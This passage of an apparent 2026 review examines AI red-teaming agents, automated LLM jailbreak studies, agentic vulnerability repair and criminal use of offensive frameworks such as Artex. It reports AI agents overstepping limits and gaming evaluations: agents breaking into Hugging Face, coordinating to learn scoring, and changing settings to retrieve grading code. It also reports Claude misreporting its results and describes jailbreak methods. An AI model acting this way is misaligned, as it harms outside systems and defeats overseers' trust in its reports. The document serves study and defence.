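*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents a Dreadnode product, an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, selects from more than 45 attack methods, runs them and writes up the findings. Dreadnode tested it on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2025. The agent ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, without the operator writing any code, and the paper reports a success rate of about 85%.

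The paper's own counts suggest a success rate below 85%. The agent classed 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. Subtracting the 421 full and partial jailbreaks from those findings leaves 152, which is also the number of findings rated low severity. The 85% therefore seems to count 152 refusals as successes.

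One model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can overestimate severity, and their product lets a person correct the labels. Llama Scout was also a weak target. By the company's count, 80% of attacks succeeded even without added disguises such as translation or role play. The test did not compare the product with plain requests, another tool or a human expert, so it shows that the product is quick and easy to use but not that it finds more than the alternatives. The claim that the product cuts the work from weeks to hours rests on the company's experience rather than a timed comparison.

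### How 97% can mean 68 out of 70

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used a much simpler attacker in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They instructed four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to talk another model into helping with a harmful request. Each attacker had a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models about each of 70 requests. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if it scored 5, which meant it gave detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

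Overall, the attacks succeeded on 68 of the 70 requests (97.14%). An attack on a request counted as successful if any of the four attackers got a 5 from any of the nine targets, so each request was tried in 36 conversations. If each conversation had just a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the attacks would still succeed on about 98% of the requests.

Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained the top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or lost track of its role as attacker. The targets differed even more. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests and against GPT-4o on 61%, but against Claude 4 Sonnet on only two of the 70.

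Whether the 97% matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants harmful instructions can ask any model, so only the most compliant one matters. But misusing a particular company's assistant requires getting past the safeguards of the model the company chose, and the chance of that could be anywhere from 3% to 90%.

The conversations clearly helped, since no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than three of the 70 requests when the researchers sent them directly. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, also did badly as an attacker, with four top scores in 900 replies on a smaller set of requests. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is essential, although one weak attacker is thin evidence. AutoRedTeamer and RedCodeAgent had high success rates with older, non-reasoning models, perhaps because their tools and memory made up for the lack of reasoning ability.

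The researchers also conclude that jailbreaking is now cheap and open to non-experts. But they had refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing and included a list of persuasion strategies, which the attacking models mostly followed. The attacker did not appear to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. Much of the skill therefore lay in writing the instructions, which the researchers have not published. A beginner could probably repeat the attack with a copy of them, but would otherwise have to work out something similar first.

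### Defences tested on fixed attacks

Testing a safeguard on a list of old attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester changes the attack in response to the defence, as a determined attacker would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Other experiments also found a benefit from adapting attacks, though its size varies. AutoRedTeamer compares its agent with AIR-Bench, a set of test prompts that people had prepared in advance. The fixed prompts succeeded against Llama 3 8B 21% of the time, and the agent's prompts succeeded 90% of the time. The gap exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because the agent wrote its own requests from the names of risk categories and replaced those that kept failing. Its final set therefore contained more requests that happened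 to work.

The HarmBench results are a better comparison, since every method started from the same 240 requests. Replacing the best fixed method with the agent raised the success rate from 63% to 82% on Llama 3.1 70B, from 39% to 69% on GPT-4o and from 14% to 28% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who had tested only fixed prompts would have missed about half of the requests on which Claude could fail. But the three optimisation tools, which also adapt to the target's replies, succeeded only 2% to 5% of the time on Claude, less often than the best fixed prompt, so an adaptive test can also overstate the strength of a defence if the attacker is weak.

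*Claudini* reports that attack methods discovered by AI agents succeeded in 100% of prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier automated method succeeded in 82%.

Hagendorff and colleagues tested their own simple defence, in which every message to the target included a fixed reminder to refuse harmful requests. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a jailbreak. This is promising, but the researchers had developed the attacker's instructions for undefended targets and did not rewrite them to get around the reminder, although DeepSeek-R1 could adjust within a conversation. They also did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless requests.

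### Human attackers and newer models

The most demanding adaptive test among these studies used human attackers. In the 2025 contest, contestants broke even the most resistant model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, 1,613 times in about 110,000 chats. Gray Swan reports that the five leading contestants each made 924 "unique breaks". The contest had 968 possible combinations of 22 models and 44 forbidden behaviours, so each of the five apparently broke about 95% of them within a month.

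Three of these studies targeted GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded in 2.4% of the contest's chats, on 61% of Hagendorff and colleagues' requests and on 69% of AutoRedTeamer's. The model was broadly the same, but the contest counted each chat separately, while the other two studies counted a request as a success if any attempt succeeded. All three also used different tasks and judges. Because of these differences, the figures don't show whether agents or people are better at breaking GPT-4o.

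Newer models were not always harder to break. In Hagendorff and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, both released in 2025. The developer seems to have mattered more than the release date. Anthropic's models were the most resistant in that test, in the AutoRedTeamer comparison and in the contest.

All named targets in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's 2026 result for Mythos 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark suggests that resistance to at least one kind of attack has improved since then. But the attackers have improved too. The models behind RedCodeAgent and AutoRedTeamer were modest even at the time, and a current model in either scaffold would probably find more weaknesses in the old targets. How it would do against current safeguards is much less certain, because those have also changed.

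## What attacking and defending agents share and where they differ

An agent that finds a way into a system has also done part of the work of fixing the flaw. The largest test of systems that do both jobs is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in open-source programs, proving that the flaws were real and repairing them, all without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of all seven systems and the competition's records. Zhang and several co-authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but the paper also describes that team's failures.

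### The parts they share

Attack and repair both begin with understanding how a program can fail. An agent building an exploit has to work out which inputs reach the faulty code, while one writing a patch has to work out what causes the fault and what else depends on that code. The finalists used many of the same tools for both jobs. In five systems, agents built proofs using static analysers, debuggers and records of the program running. For repair, all seven systems could search the project's code, four used reports from static analysers, and four could watch the program run.

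Attacking and defending agents also share planning methods. Three systems split the work of building a proof between two agents, one to work out how to reach the faulty code and one to work out how to trigger the fault. Trail of Bits, which came second, divided repair among four agents that diagnosed the cause, chose a strategy, wrote the patch and analysed failures. Theori, which came third, kept one list of suspected bugs and used it to build proofs, write patches and judge warnings from other tools.

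Offensive and defensive agents differ more in their memory. According to Shahriar and colleagues, offensive agents mostly need to keep track of one long job, so they store task trees and graphs. Agents that watch a network have to find a few relevant entries among huge numbers of logs and alerts, so they rely more on searching stored evidence. Offensive agents typically fail by planning badly or losing track of earlier steps, while defensive agents typically fail by raising so many false alarms that analysts stop paying attention.

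Attacking and defending agents can both check their work by running an exploit against an isolated copy of the target, the attacker to confirm that it succeeds and the defender to confirm that it fails after the patch.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) follows one flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, through all these steps. A logged-in user could delete another customer's project because the server never checked whether the user had permission.

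In the discovery task, an agent received the source code and two test accounts. To prove the flaw was real, it logged in as one user, deleted the other user's project and confirmed that the project was gone. In the repair task, an agent made the server check that the project belonged to the user's organisation. The evaluators then restarted the patched software and ran their own version of the attack, which failed to delete the project. Other tests confirmed that users could still register, log in and manage projects.

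The last step depends on having a proof. Lunary's ordinary tests passed both before and after the repair, so without a proof the agent could not have told a real fix from an edit that changed nothing important. A repair agent therefore often needs an exploit generator.

A defending agent doesn't always need a complete attack to prove a flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a proof only had to make the program misbehave, for example by crashing, which may fall far short of giving an attacker control. The semifinal required each system to prove a flaw itself before repairing it, which put systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery at a disadvantage. But the proof can also come from someone else. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against the proofs from all seven teams.

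Three finalists also wrote patches for suspected flaws that they could not prove. They considered these patches risky, so they limited the number and submitted them late. The approach sometimes worked. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for real flaws that nobody had planted, including three submitted without a proof of the flaw. In one program, a function contained the same mistake in five places, and some systems fixed all five after proving only some of them.

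A repair can also be wrong even when the proof of the flaw no longer works. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two simpler agents a working proof for each of the competition's 63 planted flaws. For 53 of the flaws, one agent, the general coding agent Claude Code, produced patches that passed every automatic check, but experts who read those patches judged 20 of them (38%) to be wrong. They judged 26 of the other agent's 57 patches (46%) to be wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by capping the number of times a faulty loop could run. Others changed what the program did, and one made an image library colour the edges of pictures incorrectly.

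The best finalists did better, probably because they tested patches against several proofs or had a model review them. About 16% of the winning team's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong. A third team, Shellphish, had no wrong patches, though this may reflect strict filtering and the flaws it happened to patch.

### Results of the AI Cyber Challenge

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The announcement gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the systems patched, but that is 43 out of all 63. They patched 80% of the 54 they found. A flaw counts if any of the seven systems succeeded, so someone running only one should expect lower rates.

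Zhang, Park and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on the same programs. It found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Language models helped most where an input had to follow a complicated format and where the systems only had to search a recent change to the code.

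The final ranking is weak evidence about which design is best. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, largely because its system kept running. The systems in second and third place stopped scoring partway through, probably after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably used only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

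DARPA's presentation defines its widely quoted figure of $152 as the cost per success, where a success is one proof, one patch, one correct judgement of a warning or one correct grouping of these. Repairing a flaw from start to finish therefore takes several successes. The figure also seems to leave out computing costs. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would mean about 2,400 successes, but their scores imply only 400 to 700. The $82,000 they spent on language models would mean about 540, which is within that range. If 540 is right, the full cost was about $670 per success.

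The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found real flaws in the programs. DARPA first counted 18, and the systems had patched 11 of them, all in Java. CyberScoop reported that they patched none of those in C code. Zhang, Park and colleagues later reported 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

All seven teams released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that the systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. The researchers built a framework that runs such systems on an ordinary local setup and moved the winning system to it. That system then found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

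The teams themselves had more success. DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on real software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Exploiting and patching the same flaws

BountyBench tests agents on attacking and repairing the same flaws. It contains 25 real systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw has three tasks, called Detect, Exploit and Patch. In Detect, the agent has to find a flaw without being told what it is. In the other two, it gets a description of the flaw and has to build a working exploit or repair the code. Zhang, Ji and colleagues gave each of eight agents up to three attempts per task.

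| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five custom agents | 37.5% to 67.5% | 35% to 60% |

The three commercial coding agents were much better at patching than at exploiting, while the custom agents were about equally good at both. The scaffold seems to explain much of this difference. The same model, o3-high, patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex CLI but no more than 60% in the custom scaffold, which offered only a terminal and no special tools for editing code. A developer can therefore shift an agent towards defence or attack without changing the model.

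The Patch scores are probably too high, because a patch passes if it defeats one known exploit and the other tests still succeed. The same kind of check let through many wrong patches in the experiment with Claude Code. Detection was by far the hardest task, with a best score of 12.5%, or five of the 40 flaws. Attackers and defenders both need to detect flaws, so better detection helps both.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones are far better. In November, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked first with 80% on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests finding and patching bugs on a different set of tasks. The eight best models scored within about five percentage points of each other, but their cost per test ranged from 5 cents to $5.11. Both a small software project and almost any attacker could afford the cheaper ones.

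### Attack and defence in the same match

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set agents against each other on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4 in CAI, an open-source agent framework. The defenders had full administrator access to their team's machine, while the attackers had only the address of their target.

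| Result | Teams (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw almost twice as often as attackers got in. Balassone and colleagues calculate that a gap this large would appear about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. But they treat the 46 results as independent, although both teams in a match had the same machine with the same flaws. A paired permutation test on the published results, which counts each match as one observation, gives a probability of about 4.9%, just under the usual 5% threshold.

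The defenders' lead disappeared once their services also had to stay available. The defenders often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login, and people sometimes had to redirect them. Of the 11 matches with a winner, only three were decided by captured flags, and the other eight went to the team whose services had stayed up more.

Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near-parity between attack and defence, but 46 results are too few to establish that. When a successful defence must also preserve availability, the data are consistent with anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. The attack and defence rates also measure different things, since a defender who patches one flaw may leave two others open, and a machine can escape intrusion because the attacker was incompetent. Fifteen minutes was also short for an attack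 with several stages. The contest provides better evidence about the harm hasty repairs can do to a running machine than about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

A defender with more time can avoid that problem by working on a copy of the system. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI looked for faulty settings in a copy of its research platform that had the same defences and monitoring as the live platform but no real data. It assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or login secrets.

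The staff tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code. This was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. They found that many described deliberate design choices or problems that another part of the code already prevented. In the second, an agent probed a running copy of the platform by itself, and in the third, a security researcher directed the agent and approved each action.

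Both kinds of probing uncovered a faulty setting that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole attack for less than £150, and the entire project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens. Neither figure includes the two weeks of staff time.

The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. An attacker with a researcher's account might have found the same five steps, since the agents found them by probing rather than by reading the source code. But AISI could let its agents fail without consequences and could fix what they found.

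### Why defensive agents have less authority

Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 113 systems that use agents for security work and classed 60 of them (53%) as offensive or dual use. From how each system worked, they recorded which stages of attack or defence it covered. A system could cover several of the seven attack stages, from reconnaissance to removing data, and the seven defence stages, from detection to response.

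Some tools labeled "dual use" are uncomfortably close to attack tools. MalGEN, which its developers present as a platform for defensive research, writes malware by itself. About half of its samples evaded every detection engine on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs.

To compare autonomy, Shahriar and colleagues used only the systems whose stages were all on one side.

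| Authority | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3: acts from start to finish | 39 | 5 |
| Level 2: needs approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| Level 1: assists a person | 3 | 15 |
| Level 0: only recommends | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 47 | 35 |

83% of the offensive systems act fully autonomously, compared with 14% of the defensive ones. The gap is too large to be chance, but the way the researchers chose the systems probably widens it. They left out dual-use systems, which presumably include the AI Cyber Challenge finalists. Those finalists proved and patched flaws without human approval. Many of the offensive agents also ran in isolated test environments, where mistakes harm nobody, while developers often design defensive agents for security teams protecting live networks. Shahriar and colleagues think developers restrict defensive agents mainly for safety and accountability.

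David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that these restrictions are hard to avoid. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. A typical problem for an attacker is whether an exploit works. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument that this gives attacking agents a clear signal of success, which automated tools work well with. Defenders often have no equivalent signal, because a quiet network may be well protected or just not under attack.

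Defenders also risk more from a mistake, because they act on the live system that their organisation depends on, while an attacker's mistake may only make the attack fail. A bad patch can cut off remote access for all employees, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from operating. Someone has to weigh that risk and answer for the outcome, so Chismon concludes that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers.

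Chismon's argument is strongest for emergency responses such as disabling accounts or disconnecting machines. The CAI contest supports it, since defending agents there often took their own services down. The argument is weaker for repairing code, where an agent can check that the original exploit now fails and the tests pass before the patch reaches users. A patch can still be wrong after passing every test, so these checks are less reliable evidence of success than gaining access is for an attacker. Attackers on a monitored network also risk detection each time they retry.

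Chismon does see a role for defensive agents, but recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for analysts, and judging each further step by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those measures, an agent could probably isolate one employee's laptop, because someone can reconnect it in a minute, but it should not change a firewall rule for a whole hospital without approval. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a programme that will use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, although Chismon calls safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and the NCSC are more hopeful, suggesting that AI could greatly improve defence, including through stronger systems and better threat detection.

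### How far shared parts mean equal benefit

Defenders have advantages over attackers who use the same agent. They usually have the source code, the design documents and a copy to test on. They can search new code before releasing it, the stage at which the AI Cyber Challenge systems were especially good at finding flaws that fuzzers miss. They can also remove a flaw permanently, and one patch can protect every user of a program. Attackers can read open-source code too, so for that software the defender's remaining advantages are the chance to search it first and the ability to repair it.

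Looking first is worth most when attackers use similar agents. Suppose a program has ten flaws and an agent has an 80% chance of finding each one. The defender runs the agent and fixes everything it finds, which leaves two flaws on average. An attacker then runs the same agent. If the two searches are independent, the attacker still has an 83% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed:

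1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.8)^10

If an attacker and a defender use the same agent, and it always misses the same flaws, the attacker finds nothing the defender missed. An agent probably misses some flaws every time and others only on some runs. Nine of the 63 planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge escaped all seven systems, which suggests that different agents miss some of the same flaws. An attacker with a newer model or a larger budget would find some of the flaws that the defender's agent missed, so the defender would have to search again whenever models improve.

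The calculation also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw correctly and that users install the repairs. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that even good systems get about one patch in five or six wrong. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which leaves users who install it late worse off than before its release. CVE-Genie, for example, used developers' fixes to rebuild exploits.

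Early evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates after June, but that attacks had not risen comparably by late September. Chismon still expected attacks that use AI to increase, because automated defences would have trouble keeping up.

Shared parts therefore give attackers and defenders similar abilities to find and prove flaws, but not similar benefits. Defenders probably gain more where a developer actively maintains the software, searches it for flaws before release and can deliver updates quickly. Attackers probably gain more against organisations that run old systems, install updates slowly and don't monitor their networks. If a company takes three months to install a patch, it stays exposed to the flaw for those months, even if an agent wrote the patch in 45 minutes.

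## Criminal use of red-team agents, and authorised tests that harmed others

In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Many of the attackers were using software that others had written for red teams. These programs, which the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, are downloadable scaffolds that turn a general language model into an offensive agent.

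The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post by David Chismon and two colleagues, covers defending against these frameworks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the post's description of them as software "originally designed for red teaming being applied beyond its defensive purpose". Artex is currently the most prominent, and the post also names Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Attackers run them on cheap open-weight models or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

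### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

The frameworks work faster and search more exhaustively than attackers who work without them. They also learn from failures immediately and cost little to run on many targets at once. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

The NCSC found no new weaknesses among those attackers exploited. It also says that the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability, yet it credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the uplift is in speed and persistence rather than technique. For example, an agent can find in minutes an access key that might once have sat on a public server for years.

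This finding is more modest than AISI's results on Zero Energy, where the best models built their own tools to get through a well-protected network. But criminals mostly run cheaper models and can choose easier targets. Judging by the NCSC's account, attackers did not need to do much in the autumn of 2026.

The frameworks also try so many things in quick succession that network monitoring should easily detect them, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be built for stealth. Detection helps only if somebody responds in time. The FBI says some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, so a hospital where one analyst reads the alerts each morning would learn of the attack after it was over.

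NCSC officials write that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by following established good practice. That may be slightly optimistic, since the agency sees only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Good practice is also hard to apply everywhere. If an organisation has 400 systems on the internet and follows good practice on 99% of them, four are left, and an agent that searches exhaustively will probably find them.

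The FBI's advice goes further on speed. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, recommends that organisations revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review the decision afterwards. Chismon's doubts about letting AI act freely on live systems don't rule this out, since a fixed rule can do it without an AI agent. The notice also recommends automated testing to find an intruder's likely routes in advance, which is the job these frameworks were meant to do. (Its "super intelligence" simply means artificial intelligence. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires the term.)

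### Artex

The FBI had already issued an alert about Artex on 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). An operator gives Artex a goal in ordinary language, and several agents turn it into commands and run them with little further input from the operator. Artex has no model of its own but can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and others. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' copies that investigators examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible guardrails for this kind of work.

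According to the FBI, the developer published Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security tests. The FBI says criminals had used it by August. The developer made the code unavailable on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then other people had copied and modified it, and there was also a paid version. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, adds that the developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with the tool.

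Researchers can count some of the running copies of Artex because their control pages, or consoles, are open to the internet. The FBI's alert cites more than 1,600 in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) repeats a larger count from The Hacker News, of 8,427 consoles between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code, so the withdrawal didn't stop Artex from spreading. These counts don't show how many criminals use Artex, because researchers and red teams also run it, and an operator who moves to a new server may be counted twice.

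The FBI describes two campaigns. In one, attackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. In the other, attackers compromised customers of a backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT management company, and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to a group backed by the Chinese state, which would mean that Artex's users include state-backed groups as well as petty criminals.

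Amazon found groups using Artex to steal the keys that give access to AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. Published costs per exploit assume that the person running the agent pays for the model. Here the victims paid, so the number of attempts a group could make depended mainly on how many keys it could steal.

Artex also provides some evidence on whether agents reduce the skill an attacker needs, which none of the published comparisons with human testers directly measured. The FBI writes that the framework lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Johnson reports a case from Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker gave the model the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked it to find a way in, without explaining how to survey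 the network or which services to try. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a common type of database flaw.

This case shows how little instruction an agent needs, but it is weaker evidence about the skill of the person giving it, because an expert might also type one short sentence, having learned that more is unnecessary. Loui attributes the result to the scaffold and the model's training, and expects them to make even older open-weight models dangerous "in the right hands". That phrase, which is Johnson's, suggests that some skill still helps.

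### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission found the first signs of an attack on its systems on 22 October 2026 and publicly confirmed the attack on 19 November. This was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but named neither the tool nor the attackers. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the tool as Artex. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes more than ten days of disruption to personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services.

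Some of that disruption may have come from the response. The Commission said it had taken several services offline as a protective measure but has not said how much of the downtime this caused. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff data broadly and knew of no ransom demand, although the Commission had notified some affected individuals. The investigation is still open.

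It is also unclear whether the attackers needed AI. The Commission had disclosed two other intrusions earlier in 2026, one through Ivanti software and one into its cloud systems, and officials have not linked the three. The October attack shows that somebody used an AI tool against a large public institution and caused real trouble, but not whether a person with ordinary tools would have failed or just taken longer.

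### An earlier case: the 2025 espionage campaign

Similar misuse predates Artex. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September, then banned the accounts and notified the victims and the authorities.

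The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. This is roughly level 2 on Shahriar and colleagues' scale, where an agent waits for approval at important steps. The operators chose the targets, relied mainly on ordinary open-source security tools, and told Claude that the work was legitimate defensive testing.

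Outside researchers doubted how much of this was new. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes security specialists who thought attackers were unlikely to be getting far better results from these models than everyone else. They also pointed out that few break-ins had succeeded, and compared the AI with older hacking tools that had helped attackers without transforming what they could do. Other critics complained that Anthropic published no technical traces that defenders could use to check the story or search their own networks.

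Anthropic's own report partly supported the sceptics. Claude had overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as secret. Research systems needed validators because of the same kinds of false success.

The 80% to 90% figure also depends on what one counts. An agent that sends thousands of requests will have done nearly all the work by volume, even if the few human decisions took most of the skill. The agencies' warnings a year later make it much more credible than it was in 2025 that attackers can hand much of an intrusion to an agent, but they don't confirm the percentage. The group's success rate is still unclear because Anthropic did not give an exact number of breaches.

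### What incident counts can show

Official warnings rarely include numbers. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It names Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). The FBI's December notice also gives no total, and Skinner adds that it names no victims and announces no arrests. Switzerland, however, has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup.

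The confirmed cases are few, but they are good evidence that attackers use red-team agents on real organisations, that some get in, and that this happens in several countries. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, all describing familiar attacks that now move faster. The alerts are not entirely independent, though, because agencies share information and may be describing some of the same campaigns.

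Incident counts can't show how often the agents succeed, because most failed attempts go unreported. Some widely quoted figures count attempts rather than breaches. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers tried to enter accounts belonging to 2,250 organisations. CrowdStrike linked a group it calls Vapor Panda to an October campaign that used Artex to target more than 200 organisations, some of which may not have been breached.

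Incidents can rise even if each attack is less likely to succeed. Suppose attackers used to try 1,000 organisations a month and got into 1% of them, or ten. If agents let them try 10,000 a month and the success rate halves to 0.5%, they get into 50. The agencies' emphasis on speed and scale suggests that something like this is happening, but none of them has published the figures needed to check.

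It is uncertain how much attacks have increased overall. When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements can both be true if attackers switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if reports from the autumn took time to come in. Some security companies blame AI for a surge in incidents they can't keep up with, while others see no such surge (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

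Counts of AI attacks also depend on investigators recognising that AI was used. They can often identify Artex by the distinctive traces it leaves, but an attacker could change some of these. Counts based on those traces will therefore include careless operators more often than careful ones. An alert also tells defenders what to look for, so reports may rise after it even if attacks do not.

It is also a mistake to blame AI for every failure. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several large banks within days of the FBI's alert. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, stresses that officials had not linked any of them to Artex. Johnson writes that some of the outages seem to have come partly from the rush to install patches for flaws that AI had found. If so, the defensive use of AI contributed to them.

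### Authorised tests that reached outside systems

During 2026, several organisations reported that agents in their own tests had reached systems belonging to others. The organisations had authorised the tests, but that authorisation did not cover systems whose owners had not given permission.

In the best-known case, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI disclosed the incident the same month and later called it a "warning shot". METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also reported that five agents had changed evaluation settings and retrieved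 private grading code on its own research computers. California has since sued the company.

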